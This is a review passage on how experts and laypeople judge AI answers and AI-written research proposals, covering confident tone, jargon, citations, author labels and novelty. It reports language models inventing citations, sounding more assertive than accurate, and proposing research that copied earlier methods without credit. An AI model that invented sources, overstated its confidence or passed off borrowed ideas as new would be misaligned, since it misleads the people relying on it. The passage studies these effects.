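The raters agreed more about empathy than about accuracy. Guo and colleagues measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if the raters gave identical scores. The single-rater correlation was 0.32 for empathy and 0.09 for accuracy. Accuracy may have been harder to judge, or the answers may have differed too little in accuracy for the raters to rank them consistently.

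The raters also flagged safety concerns about equally often, in 10.0% of ratings for the system and 10.4% for the doctors, even though they scored the system higher for accuracy. This pattern could come from a halo effect or from a real difference in accuracy, since an answer can interpret glucose readings more accurately without being any safer.

A meta-analysis that seems to strengthen the case for warmth combines professional and lay ratings. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, pooled empathy scores from four studies and found an advantage for chatbots of 1.02 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.44 to 1.60. The 2023 Reddit study was not among the four. One study surveyed patients with multiple sclerosis, another had patients rate answers from an online platform, and a third used both doctors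 and patients. The pooled figure therefore doesn't measure how much warmer professionals find chatbot answers.

Richter and colleagues also report the wrong empathy scores for the third study, which concerned bowel disease. They give averages of 3.98 for ChatGPT and 3.95 for doctors, but in the original study those are the scores for overall quality.

### Studies in which the chatbot did not win

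The bowel disease study, *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is one of the clearer exceptions. It compared ChatGPT, again running on GPT-3.5, with a Chinese book for people with ulcerative colitis and Crohn's disease, using the answers to 263 questions from the book. Eight specialists had written most of the book, with help from 55 other practitioners and five experienced patients, and it had gone through nine printings.

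Three specialist doctors and three patients judged every pair. Together, they chose ChatGPT's answer 48.4% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. The doctors' scores showed no significant difference in overall quality or empathy, but they rated ChatGPT's answers as more complete and the book's as more accurate. The patients rated ChatGPT's answers as both more complete and more accurate, and the book's as more empathetic.

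The professionals gave ChatGPT credit for completeness but noticed a difference in accuracy that the patients did not. One of the specialists called its answers superficial and said they showed little understanding of how well drugs work or when to monitor patients. The three doctors may have been biased, because they were coauthors of the study and the research team had helped compile the book. Only patients who had never read it could take part, but the doctors may have recognised some of the answers.

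The book did especially well on 20 questions that patients had helped to answer, mostly about the emotional side of the disease. Its human-written answers to these scored significantly higher than ChatGPT's. Chatbots therefore don't always have an advantage in warmth, and may lose it when the human writers know what the patient is going through and write carefully.

Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) found a far more lopsided result in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice on medicines. They used 70 queries that clinicians had sent to the drug information centre of Hannover Medical School in Germany. Nearly all concerned a particular patient, and many were about side effects or drug combinations. Doctors and pharmacists at the centre draft each answer, and a senior doctor discusses and approves it. ChatGPT, again running on GPT-3.5, answered the same queries in German.

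Three doctors with different levels of experience compared the answers. The table shows the share of pairs in which each doctor preferred the centre's answer, and the share of answers in which each reported a factual error.

| Rater | Preferred the centre's answer | Errors in the centre's answers | Errors in ChatGPT's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident, 1 year of practice | 98.6% | 5.7% | 45.7% |
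| Resident, 4 years of practice | 97.1% | 7.1% | 32.9% |
| Clinical pharmacologist, 23 years of practice | 100% | 17.1% | 55.7% |

Some of ChatGPT's mistakes were serious. It described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give together with an antibiotic, as a sedative. Some of the errors the raters found in the centre's answers were omissions, such as failing to mention a possible interaction.

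ChatGPT's answers had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the centre's, but the extra length did not make up for clearly worse content. ChatGPT's language did not explain its poor results. The resident with four years of practice preferred ChatGPT's answer in only two of the 70 cases, despite giving both sources a median of 5 out of 5 for language. The other two raters thought the centre's language was better, but by a smaller margin than its information.

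The specialist reported the most errors in both sets of answers. This fits the idea that greater expertise helps people notice errors despite good writing, but there was only one rater at each level of expertise, so the difference could also be personal. The three raters often disagreed about which answers contained errors, even though they almost always agreed on which answer was better.

Raters can prefer doctors' answers even when they find a chatbot's warmer. Richter and colleagues describe a Chinese study of questions about autism in which ChatGPT had the highest empathy scores but the doctors' answers were slightly more useful. The evaluators preferred the doctors' answers 46.9% of the time, ChatGPT's 34.9%, and a Chinese chatbot's the rest of the time.

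### Why the results differ

The five main comparisons differed in much more than the chatbot's tone:

| Study | Human answers | Chatbot | Professional raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | Volunteers' replies on Reddit | GPT-3.5 | 5 health professionals | Chatbot chosen 78.6% of the time |
| Brooks and colleagues | Highly rated replies on Reddit | GPT-4 | 52 doctors | Chatbot ranked above doctor in about 79% of pairs |
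| Guo and colleagues | Specialists' replies, written for the study | GPT-5.1 with guidelines | 6 diabetes specialists | Chatbot 0.78 points higher out of 5 |
| Yan and colleagues | Edited book for patients | GPT-3.5 | 3 bowel specialists, plus 3 patients | Chatbot chosen 48.4% of the time by all six |
| Krichevsky and colleagues | Reviewed advice to clinicians | GPT-3.5 | 3 doctors | Doctor's answer chosen 97% to 100% of the time |

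Differences in the effort behind the human answers fit the pattern best. The chatbot beat replies by individual doctors, but not a book that many people had worked on or advice that a senior doctor had approved. Krichevsky and colleagues estimate that the centre's staff typically spent 30 to 120 minutes on an answer. The specialists in the glucose study had no time limit, but their short answers suggest that they spent much less. If effort is the main reason, the professionals in the Reddit studies may have been right to prefer the chatbot, because its answers contained more of what a patient needed.

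The difficulty of the questions probably mattered too. People on Reddit mostly asked about common worries, for which general advice is often enough. The Hannover queries required detailed knowledge of drugs and of the patient, and GPT-3.5 often got the facts wrong. But Krichevsky and colleagues also cite a Danish study in which clinicians also asked about medicines. Its evaluators rated GPT-3.5's answers as equal to or better than the doctors' in 80% of cases, and GPT-4's in 98%. This evidence is weaker because the evaluators knew which answers came from the chatbot and were not independent of the study, but it suggests that difficult questions alone do not ensure that doctors' answers will be rated higher.

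The Hannover raters also had to report whether they had found a factual error in each answer. This may have made them read more critically than the raters on the Reddit questions, who gave only a general quality score. Yet the diabetes specialists scored clinical accuracy directly and still preferred the chatbot. Asking about accuracy may help raters notice errors, but it can't reverse a preference when there are few to find. None of the studies randomly assigned raters to different instructions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

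The answers also served a different purpose. In Hannover, clinicians were asking other clinicians for technical advice, and the raters did not score empathy. Their definition of quality also favoured answers without irrelevant or redundant information. A sympathetic opening and general background might comfort a worried patient, but they would do little for a surgeon who needs to know whether two drugs are safe together.

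Newer models make fewer factual errors, which may partly explain why GPT-5.1 did well with the diabetes specialists. This can't explain why the 2023 and Hannover studies differed, because both used GPT-3.5.

Raters could often identify the source of an answer even when it was hidden. The Hannover raters recognised at least 98.6% of ChatGPT's answers, and their opinion of chatbots may have made the result more extreme. In the glucose study, the specialists identified the source correctly in 81% of ratings, and most of them tended to give higher scores to answers they believed came from the chatbot. Guo and colleagues caution that this doesn't show a bias towards chatbots, since those answers usually did come from the chatbot and also differed in style and structure.

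## Confidence, technical language and signs of authority

Warm wording matters most when the reader is a patient. Answers for professionals more often have other features that can earn trust, such as a confident tone, technical terms and references to published work. Psychologists tested how technical language affects educated audiences long before chatbots existed, and a few trials have tested how author labels affect doctors and researchers. The experiments on confidence have mostly used members of the public.

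### A confident tone

In their experiment on tone, Hosking and colleagues used five language models. The 1,500 answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The researchers instructed the models either to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to sound uncertain, as if they did not know the topic. They also varied the complexity of the language by requesting either short words suited to a child or long words and technical terms suited to an expert.

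The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which they and the researchers each found a factual error.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

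Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found about twice as many errors there as in the cautious ones. The crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in the assertive ones.

The researchers' figures are rough. Their sample of 300 answers covered five kinds, with about 60 of each, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is about eight answers. Some of that difference also reflects content, because the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The models also refused 24% of requests when told to be cautious and 3.5% when given no instruction, so the requests they answered cautiously may have been easier.

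Complex language did not hide errors from crowdworkers in this way. They reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, and the gap between their figure and the researchers' was smaller for complex answers. They did tend to score complex answers higher for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.68 for assertiveness. They also tended to see simple answers as less assertive, so the two features are hard to separate. Good answers may also sound more assertive.

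Hosking and colleagues also noticed that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence that training on human preferences increases assertiveness more than quality. It is only preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) came closer to changing tone alone in *Critical or Compliant?*. They recruited 800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each worker saw one picture with a description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's explanation. The researchers planted an error (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail) in most of the explanations. They then changed a few words to make the tone hedged ("might", "seems") or confident ("definitely", "without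 doubt"), and assigned the tones at random.

When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 50.4% of people said yes for the hedged tone, 47.0% for the neutral tone and 40.5% for the confident one. Their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system hardly changed with tone. A survey that measured only how much people trusted confident answers would have missed the effect.

These percentages appear to include explanations with no planted error, because they average 46%, which is between the rates at which people reported an error in flawed explanations (about 58%) and in sound ones (15.5%). Part of the fall may therefore come from fewer false alarms. But the effect of tone was clearest for missing steps, the hardest errors to notice. This suggests that confident wording also led people to overlook real errors. People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as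 people who had read a sound explanation.

Neither experiment tested domain experts, and the second concerned everyday moral questions on which nobody has professional training. Few if any published trials have given clinicians, lawyers or scientists the same content in different tones.

Such a trial would be hard to design, because changing how confident a text sounds can also change its claims. When a radiologist reads that a shadow is "probably benign", the word "probably" is part of the finding. A fair test would need to alter phrases that carry no information about the evidence, such as "it is clear that". It might find a smaller effect than Park and colleagues did, since an expert who already knows the answer has little need to rely on the writer's confidence. The effect might still be just as large on questions where the expert is unsure.

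### Technical language from outside the expert's field

Technical terms often let a specialist make an exact claim in a few words. So to study them as a superficial cue, researchers have added irrelevant terms or rewritten the same passage in harder or easier language.

In the best-known demonstration, *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) hired an actor to speak on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education" and gave him an impressive false biography. Knight, in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, quotes their hypothesis that a sufficiently impressive lecture could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned something even if its content was meaningless. The hour-long lecture consisted of double talk, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant jokes.

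The 55 listeners included psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers. *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* lists them as 11 people at a teacher training conference, 11 mental health educators, and 33 educators and administrators on a graduate course. The magazine Significance recounts that nobody suspected anything was wrong, and that the psychiatrists and psychologists asked many questions, were satisfied with the replies and gave the speaker high marks.

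The lecture is weak evidence about technical language. The researchers did not compare it with a sound lecture or with the same nonsense in plain words, so the listeners may have been responding to the speaker's title, his delivery or his jokes. They may also have given high marks just because they enjoyed themselves. A later replication, *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, rejected the original conclusion that an expressive speaker had seduced the audience into believing it had learned something. The listeners were also experts in health or education, and few can have known much about game theory.

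Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested experimentally how irrelevant mathematics affects judgments of research quality. The participants were 200 Americans on Mechanical Turk who reported having a postgraduate degree, in most cases a master's. They read only the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers, and scored the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100. Eriksson added a sentence to one abstract, chosen at random, that announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation. The sentence came from a paper on reaction times, and neither abstract mentioned anything its symbols could stand for.

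The meaningless equation raised scores by 4.7 points on average, but the effect depended on the participant's field:

| Field of degree | Participants | Effect of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 points |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 points |

Only the last two effects were statistically significant. Eriksson counts medicine among the fields that resisted, but 16 people are too few to show whether they did.

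Both abstracts described social research, so people with degrees in the humanities and social sciences were closer to the subject than the scientists were, but the equation impressed them more. Knowing a subject apparently does little to stop people from being impressed by a technique from another field. Experience reading research did not help either, since the equation impressed people who had read over 100 reports at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100.

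Eriksson suggests that people without mathematical training could not judge the equation for themselves, but the experiment did not test this explanation. The fields may differ in other ways, and the degrees were self-reported. Some readers may also have given the researchers the benefit of the doubt and assumed that the full paper would explain the model, which is common and often sensible when reading an abstract.

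### Technical language from the expert's own field

The main evidence that experts can resist technical language comes from Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*. They wrote good and bad explanations of 18 psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which does not explain why it happens.

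*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. The irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and among 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience course. It did not raise them among 48 neuroscience experts, who rated the good explanations lower when they contained it. The experts presumably recognised that naming a brain region did not answer the question. The students' results suggest that an introduction to the field is not enough to prevent the effect.

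Väth and colleagues repeated the test online with 430 people, of whom 84 had at least a doctorate in neuroscience or a related field. The irrelevant sentence again helped an explanation most among people with little scientific training, and its effect shrank as expertise rose. In their statistical model, which assumes a steady change from one level of expertise to the next, the effect turns negative somewhere between a science degree and a doctorate in neuroscience.

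But the experts were not clearly better at telling good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to +3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20 across all participants, and Väth and colleagues found no significant evidence that this gap grew with expertise. Some experts with years of academic experience gave 2 or 3 points to explanations that merely repeated the finding. These experts were better at resisting the cue than at noticing faults, which is a separate ability. An earlier study by Hopkins and colleagues, which Väth and colleagues cite, found a much wider gap among experts, who gave good explanations an average of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66.

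The small number of experts in these studies is a concern. Since 2008, Väth and colleagues had also run a version of the experiment with only one of the 18 findings, in a lecture for biology and biochemistry undergraduates. Results varied widely from year to year, and a clear pattern appeared only after about 400 students had taken part. In the online study, ratings differed about as much between the 18 findings as between good and bad explanations. A result from 48 experts could therefore depend heavily on who took part.

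Technical language also sways the general public more reliably in some forms than in others. Väth and colleagues report that Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis of 60 experiments found a mild but highly significant effect of neuroscience on laypeople. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found that people preferred longer explanations and explanations with neuroscience, and that the two preferences were independent, so length does not account for the effect of neuroscience.

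Jargon from other sciences has given less consistent results. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025) describes three preregistered experiments that failed to reproduce the effect by, for example, adding irrelevant chemistry to a biology explanation. In a study with 6,700 participants, technical terms made explanations harder to understand. Horizons' *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* (2025) quotes the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who co-wrote that study, as concluding that jargon "can support illusions of understanding".

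An older study of management professors complicates the idea that experts are safe in their own field. In *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, Armstrong (1980) rewrote the concluding passages of four management papers to be easier to read, using shorter sentences and simpler words and removing adjectives and adverbs that seemed unnecessary. Two of the passages also had a harder version. Then 32 professors at three American business schools, most of whom had reviewed papers for journals, read one version of each passage and rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7.

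| Passage | Easy version | Original | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-shopping | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Mail surveys | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Professional services | 3.5 | 3.6 | – |
| Optimal reneging | 2.9 | 4.6 | – |

The professors rated the research as less competent when they read the easy version, a statistically significant difference. But both of the hard versions scored slightly below the originals. The professors seem to have marked down unusually plain writing without giving extra credit for writing that was harder than normal, so the ratings do not quite support Armstrong's conclusion that academics are impressed by writing that is hard to understand.

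The professors may have had some reason to let the writing affect their ratings. Armstrong rewrote the passages alone and expected this result, and some of the words that looked unnecessary may have been qualifications that a careful researcher would want. The professors also saw only a conclusion, without methods or data, so they had little besides the writing to judge competence by. Management is a broad field too, and an expert on marketing may know little about decision theory. Still, they were all rating work from their own profession, and the way it was written made a difference.

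Armstrong also found a correlation of about 0.7 between prestige and reading difficulty across ten management journals. Prestigious journals may publish research on more difficult problems, so this correlation adds little to the experiment's evidence.

These studies suggest that people resist technical language better when it comes from their own field. The neuroscientists discounted irrelevant neuroscience and the scientists discounted a meaningless equation, while the social scientists were impressed by the equation and the health professionals sat through an hour of false game theory. But this pattern comes from comparing different experiments, and none of them tested it directly by giving the same experts nonsense from both inside and outside their field. Armstrong's professors are a partial exception to the pattern, but they were reacting to the difficulty of the prose, and the passages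 contained no irrelevant jargon for them to spot.

If the pattern holds for language models, it matters most for answers that combine several fields. A cardiologist can probably tell whether a model uses cardiology terms correctly. But the same answer may also describe a statistical method or a genetic mechanism, which the cardiologist may be little better able to judge than the social scientists were to judge Eriksson's equation.

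### Citations

A citation is useful if the paper exists and supports the claim, but it can also be a superficial cue, because a reader who doesn't check it can't tell whether it is false. In 2024, the OpenScholar researchers found that GPT-4o working on its own invented citations 78% to 90% of the time, so the presence of references was very weak evidence that the sources were real. Systems that search the literature first invent far fewer citations, but even a real paper may not support what the answer claims.

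Votes by general users suggest that many people do not check citations. On Search Arena, answers with more citations tended to win, even when the cited pages did not support the claims they were cited for. Clinicians on MedArena showed no significant preference for answers that cited sources. That result is based only on whether an answer had citations, and the clinicians voted so quickly that they could hardly have opened the sources.

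A better test would give experts three versions of one answer, one with citations that support it, one with real but irrelevant citations, and one with none. If the experts scored the first two equally and both above the third, they would be rewarding the presence of citations regardless of whether they supported the answer. Recording which links the experts opened would show whether those who checked were harder to fool.

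### The name on the work

Stronger experiments with experts have tested how apparent authorship affects judgement. Most used work written by humans, but they are directly relevant to the value of blinding. Eriksson mentions earlier studies in which the prestige of an author or institution influenced judgements of research, and a more recent trial measured the effect by changing only the name.

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known colleague. Some reviewers saw only the laureate's name, some saw only the colleague's, and some saw no name. Of those who saw the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw the colleague's. Researchers were more likely to agree to review the paper when they saw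 the famous name, so the three groups may have differed somewhat, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

A reviewer who cannot check every step of a paper might reasonably trust a well-known researcher with a long record of good work. But a reviewer's job is to judge the paper, and an expert comparing two model answers has to judge the answers. If a well-known name sways reviewers this much, showing raters which company made each model could badly distort a ranking.

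*Do as AI say* (Gaube et al., 2021) tested whether doctors treat advice differently when they think it comes from an AI system. 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine looked at chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, rated the quality of the advice and gave their own diagnosis. Human experts had produced all of the advice, some of which was wrong, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI.

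Radiologists, who had the most relevant expertise, rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had given it, while the other doctors did not. Both groups made worse diagnoses when the advice was wrong, whether or not they thought it came from an AI. A label can therefore change how experts rate an answer without changing how often its mistakes mislead them, so studies need to measure both.

The label's effect may have reversed since then, as doctors have become more used to AI. Most of the diabetes specialists in the glucose study tended to favour answers they attributed to a chatbot, though they were guessing the source rather than seeing randomly assigned labels. In the experiment by Ruben and colleagues, members of the public favoured answers labelled as a doctor's.

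People may reject a view even when it is attributed to experts. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people about a fictional city that needed flood barriers and showed them an expert panel's recommendation to set aside money for risks. The participants then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4 that argued against the panel. Most of those who had first approved the budget then rejected it. The panel could not reply to the assistant, so this does not show that people generally trust AI more than experts.

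In the same experiment, an assistant that used greetings, praise and emoji was less persuasive than a neutral one, unless it also tailored its explanations to the person's job or hobbies. A friendly manner can apparently make an answer less persuasive as well as more, at least when the reader is deciding how to spend public money.

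## Research proposals that look original

Readers can tell from a research proposal alone whether it is long or confidently written, but to tell whether its idea is new, they have to know what other people have already published. An unfamiliar name or an unusual combination of methods can therefore make an old idea look original.

Three studies from 2024 and 2025 tested model-written research proposals through ordinary expert review, months of work carrying them out, and a deliberate search for plagiarism. Most of the proposals came from one system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the results are better evidence of how experts judge originality than of how original newer models are.

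### The first reviews

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 natural language processing researchers to write one proposal each. Their language model system produced competing proposals by generating 4,000 short ideas on each topic, discarding near-duplicates, then expanding and ranking the rest.

Seventy-nine researchers, mostly doctoral students and postdocs, reviewed the proposals without knowing who or what had written them. On a 10-point scale, the model's proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. The review form defined 5 as different from existing work but not different enough for a new paper, and 6 as probably different enough. The model's proposals also scored higher for novelty in two other analyses, one that averaged the scores for each proposal and one that compared the scores each reviewer gave to the two kinds.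 Overall scores hardly differed, at 4.85 for the model's proposals and 4.68 for the human ones.

The study removed several cues in advance. Each human author picked one of seven topics, all about prompting language models, and the system wrote a proposal on the same topic. Otherwise, reviewers might have preferred the subjects the model tended to choose. The human authors and the system used the same template, with sections for the problem, the method and a step-by-step experiment plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style and format, and Si checked that the human ones had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten proposals apart were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

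Layout, tone and the reputation of the source therefore probably had little effect on the scores. Length could still have affected them, because the model's proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902. The trial of padded peer reviews found that extra length raises experts' scores, but it did not measure judgments of novelty.

The rewrite also kept the method names, because its instructions forbade changing them. One model proposal was titled "Linguistic Pivot Constellation", while a human proposal on the same topic had the plainer title "Translation with LLMs through Prompting with Long-Form Context". One of the system's early drafts, "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting", tells a model to answer as several imaginary experts and give a confidence score for each answer, a procedure that doesn't depend on physics. Names like these might make a simple method sound new, but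 nobody has tested this by changing them. They didn't guarantee a good score. Of eight sample proposals that Si and colleagues published, "Linguistic Pivot Constellation" tied for first with an overall average of 6.7, and "Semantic Divergence Minimization", also by the model, came last with 3.3.

Reviewers often complained that the model's proposals were vague about how the method would work. This vagueness could also have helped the proposals look original, because a method without details is hard to match to an existing paper.

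The reviewers may also have been right that the model's ideas were newer. Of the 49 human authors, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of their past ideas. Reviewers described many of the human proposals as small extensions of known techniques that would probably work. A model less constrained by what would work could have produced ideas that really were newer.

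### Carrying out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers turn some of the same proposals into finished projects. Each researcher received a random proposal from their preferred topics, without knowing its source. The model had written 24 of the proposals and people had written the other 19. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper on the results. 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the proposals' sources, scored the papers.

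The table compares the average scores of these 43 ideas before and after the work.

| Score out of 10 | Model's ideas, before | After | Change | Human ideas, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

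Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly further than those for the human ideas on all four measures, and the model lost its early lead. Human ideas finished slightly ahead, but none of the final differences is statistically significant when each project counts once, so the evidence that the human ideas were better is weak.

### Why the lead disappeared

One possible reason is regression toward the mean. An idea that gets a high score partly by luck will tend to score lower when other people judge it. This matters most when researchers select ideas for their high scores. Si and colleagues did not do that, but by chance the 24 model ideas had scored better in the first reviews than the model's ideas in general. Their average for expected effectiveness was 6.00, compared with 5.48 for the full set of the system's top-ranked ideas. The 19 human ideas had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10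 for all 49 human ideas.

If those differences were pure luck, they would account for about 0.8 of the 1.83 points by which the model's ideas fell further on effectiveness, and only about 0.1 of the 1.04 points on novelty. Luck may therefore have exaggerated the result, but it doesn't explain most of it.

Luck made the early scores a poor guide to individual ideas. In the first study, reviewers agreed on which ideas were among the best and worst only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Among the 43 completed projects, the correlation between early and late scores ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, depending on the measure and the source of the ideas. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, also found that the text of an idea can mislead. They compared untested rewrites of 26 ideas with the versions that researchers had carried out. In ten cases, a judge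 reading only the final text rated the rewrite higher.

Reviewers' scores are evidence against another explanation, that the model's ideas were more ambitious and the researchers carried them out badly. The two groups scored almost the same for following the original plan (6.42 and 6.48 out of 10) and for code quality (3.58 out of 5 for both), although the researchers spent less time on the model's ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113.

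The clearest damage came when the researchers, to save time and money, replaced planned human evaluations with automatic scoring in six of the model's proposals. One of these had included ratings by native speakers of several languages, which an early reviewer thought "could be a major contribution". A later reviewer criticised the finished paper for having no human ratings. None of the human proposals lost a planned human evaluation. A model can propose a large study without having to run it, so ambitious plans may act as a superficial cue. But when Si and colleagues left out these six proposals, scores for the model's ideas still fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, so the substitution explains only a small part of the result.

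Reviewers may also have applied a stricter standard once there were results to read. They spent an average of 53 minutes on each review, up from 32 in the first study, and commented much more often on missing comparisons and poor experimental design. This may be why overall scores fell for human ideas too. But a stricter standard for all ideas would also have lowered the human ideas' scores for excitement and effectiveness, which hardly changed.

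The effectiveness score also had a different meaning in the two studies. In the first, reviewers had to predict whether a method would work, and in the second they could read the results. Some of the early praise was conditional. One reviewer thought an idea was exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". The reviewers' forecasts were about right for human ideas but much too high for the model's. The model's proposals seem to have sounded more effective than they were, though the study cannot show which feature made them sound that way.

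The fall in novelty scores is the best evidence that the first reviewers rewarded the look of originality, because a disappointing experiment does not make an idea less new. It isn't conclusive, since poor results may have lowered the novelty scores through a halo effect; overall scores in the second round correlated highly with every separate score. The second group could also count papers published up to December 2024 as earlier work, five months later than the first group's limit, but this applied to human ideas as well.

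### A search for copied ideas

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested originality without waiting for results. They told 13 experts to assume that model-written research documents contained plagiarism and to look for the sources. Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals from the system that Si and colleagues had used. The other 14 were published examples from that system and from The AI Scientist, a Sakana AI tool that writes whole research papers.

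The experts scored each document from 1 (completely new) to 5 (a method that matched an earlier one step by step). A 4 meant that a document had borrowed much of its method from earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi counted 4 and 5 as plagiarism, since the documents did not credit the originals. They then asked the researchers who wrote the earlier papers to check the claims. The experts had given 18 of the 50 documents (36%) a 4 or 5, and the check confirmed plagiarism in 12 (24%). Only two documents scored 1.

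To test for originality, the system had a model compare each proposal with ten related papers. This test and a feasibility test together rejected only about 1% of proposals. To find out why such tests fail, Gupta and Pruthi had a model write 480 proposals that each deliberately copied a single paper. Automatic detectors did poorly at catching them unless they were given the original paper, because the hard part was finding it. Human reviewers also have difficulty finding sources, and may think an idea is new because they have never come across it. In the first study, one reviewer explained why an idea seemed novel by calling it "one that I have not heard of before".

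These findings have some weaknesses. Only one expert judged each of the 36 new proposals. Gupta was one of the 13 experts and had found heavy overlap in six of ten sample documents before the main study. The results include those six judgements, which the original authors checked in the same way.

The larger problem is that the experts did not search human proposals for plagiarism in the same way. When peer reviewers of the plagiarism study raised this, Gupta and Pruthi used a model to look for accusations of plagiarism in old conference reviews of human-written papers. Reviewers had made serious accusations against 0.8% to 6.3% of the papers, depending on the conference. But those reviewers were not asked to look for plagiarism, so they may have missed much of it. If human proposals contain as much unnoticed copying as the model's, copying cannot explain why reviewers scored the model's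 higher for novelty.

### What counts as copying

The two panels may have disagreed partly because they used different definitions. One reviewer on the first panel wrote that a proposal combining two well-known techniques would be "reasonably novel" if nobody had combined them before. Such a proposal could score 4 on Gupta and Pruthi's plagiarism scale if it took most of its method from the sources of those techniques without credit. The panels could therefore have agreed on the facts and still reached different verdicts. Gupta and Pruthi knew of no standard scale for measuring plagiarism of ideas.

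This matters because language models often propose combinations. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine newer models the titles and abstracts of a few related papers and asked for a new idea. In 47% to 64% of the models' ideas, the main motivation was to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the ideas in real papers. The instructions asked the models to find gaps across the papers, which probably encouraged this. A reviewer who sees only a few such proposals may find each one original and not notice the pattern. In the first study, each reviewer saw two to seven proposals, and only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the system generated on each topic were distinct.

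Researchers sometimes find it hard to say whether an AI-generated paper has plagiarized their own work. Briefly's *What counts as plagiarism?* quotes the AI researcher Byeongjun Park, who learned that a document by The AI Scientist had used methods from one of his papers without credit. The document proposed a new design for image-generating models, while Park's paper concerned how to train them. Park did not regard it as a direct copy but was surprised "by how closely the core methodology resembled that of my paper". Sakana's team has argued that many such overlaps are omissions that human authors also make.

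People also dispute who is responsible when a tool copies an idea. Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a proposal to revise the definition of plagiarism so that it clearly makes users of these tools responsible for avoiding it, since they may not know that a tool has copied something. Responsibility and intent matter when deciding on a punishment, but not when scoring novelty. A method that matches an earlier one step by step is not new, even if nobody meant to copy anything.

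For those step-by-step matches, a high novelty score would be a plain mistake. For combinations, it might be a defensible opinion.

### The effect of an order to search

The proposal "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification" described a way to estimate how confident a model should be by using several lines of reasoning. Reviewers in the first study gave it an average overall score of 6, which the review form defined as marginally good enough for a major conference. Gupta and Pruthi later used it as a case study of plagiarism.

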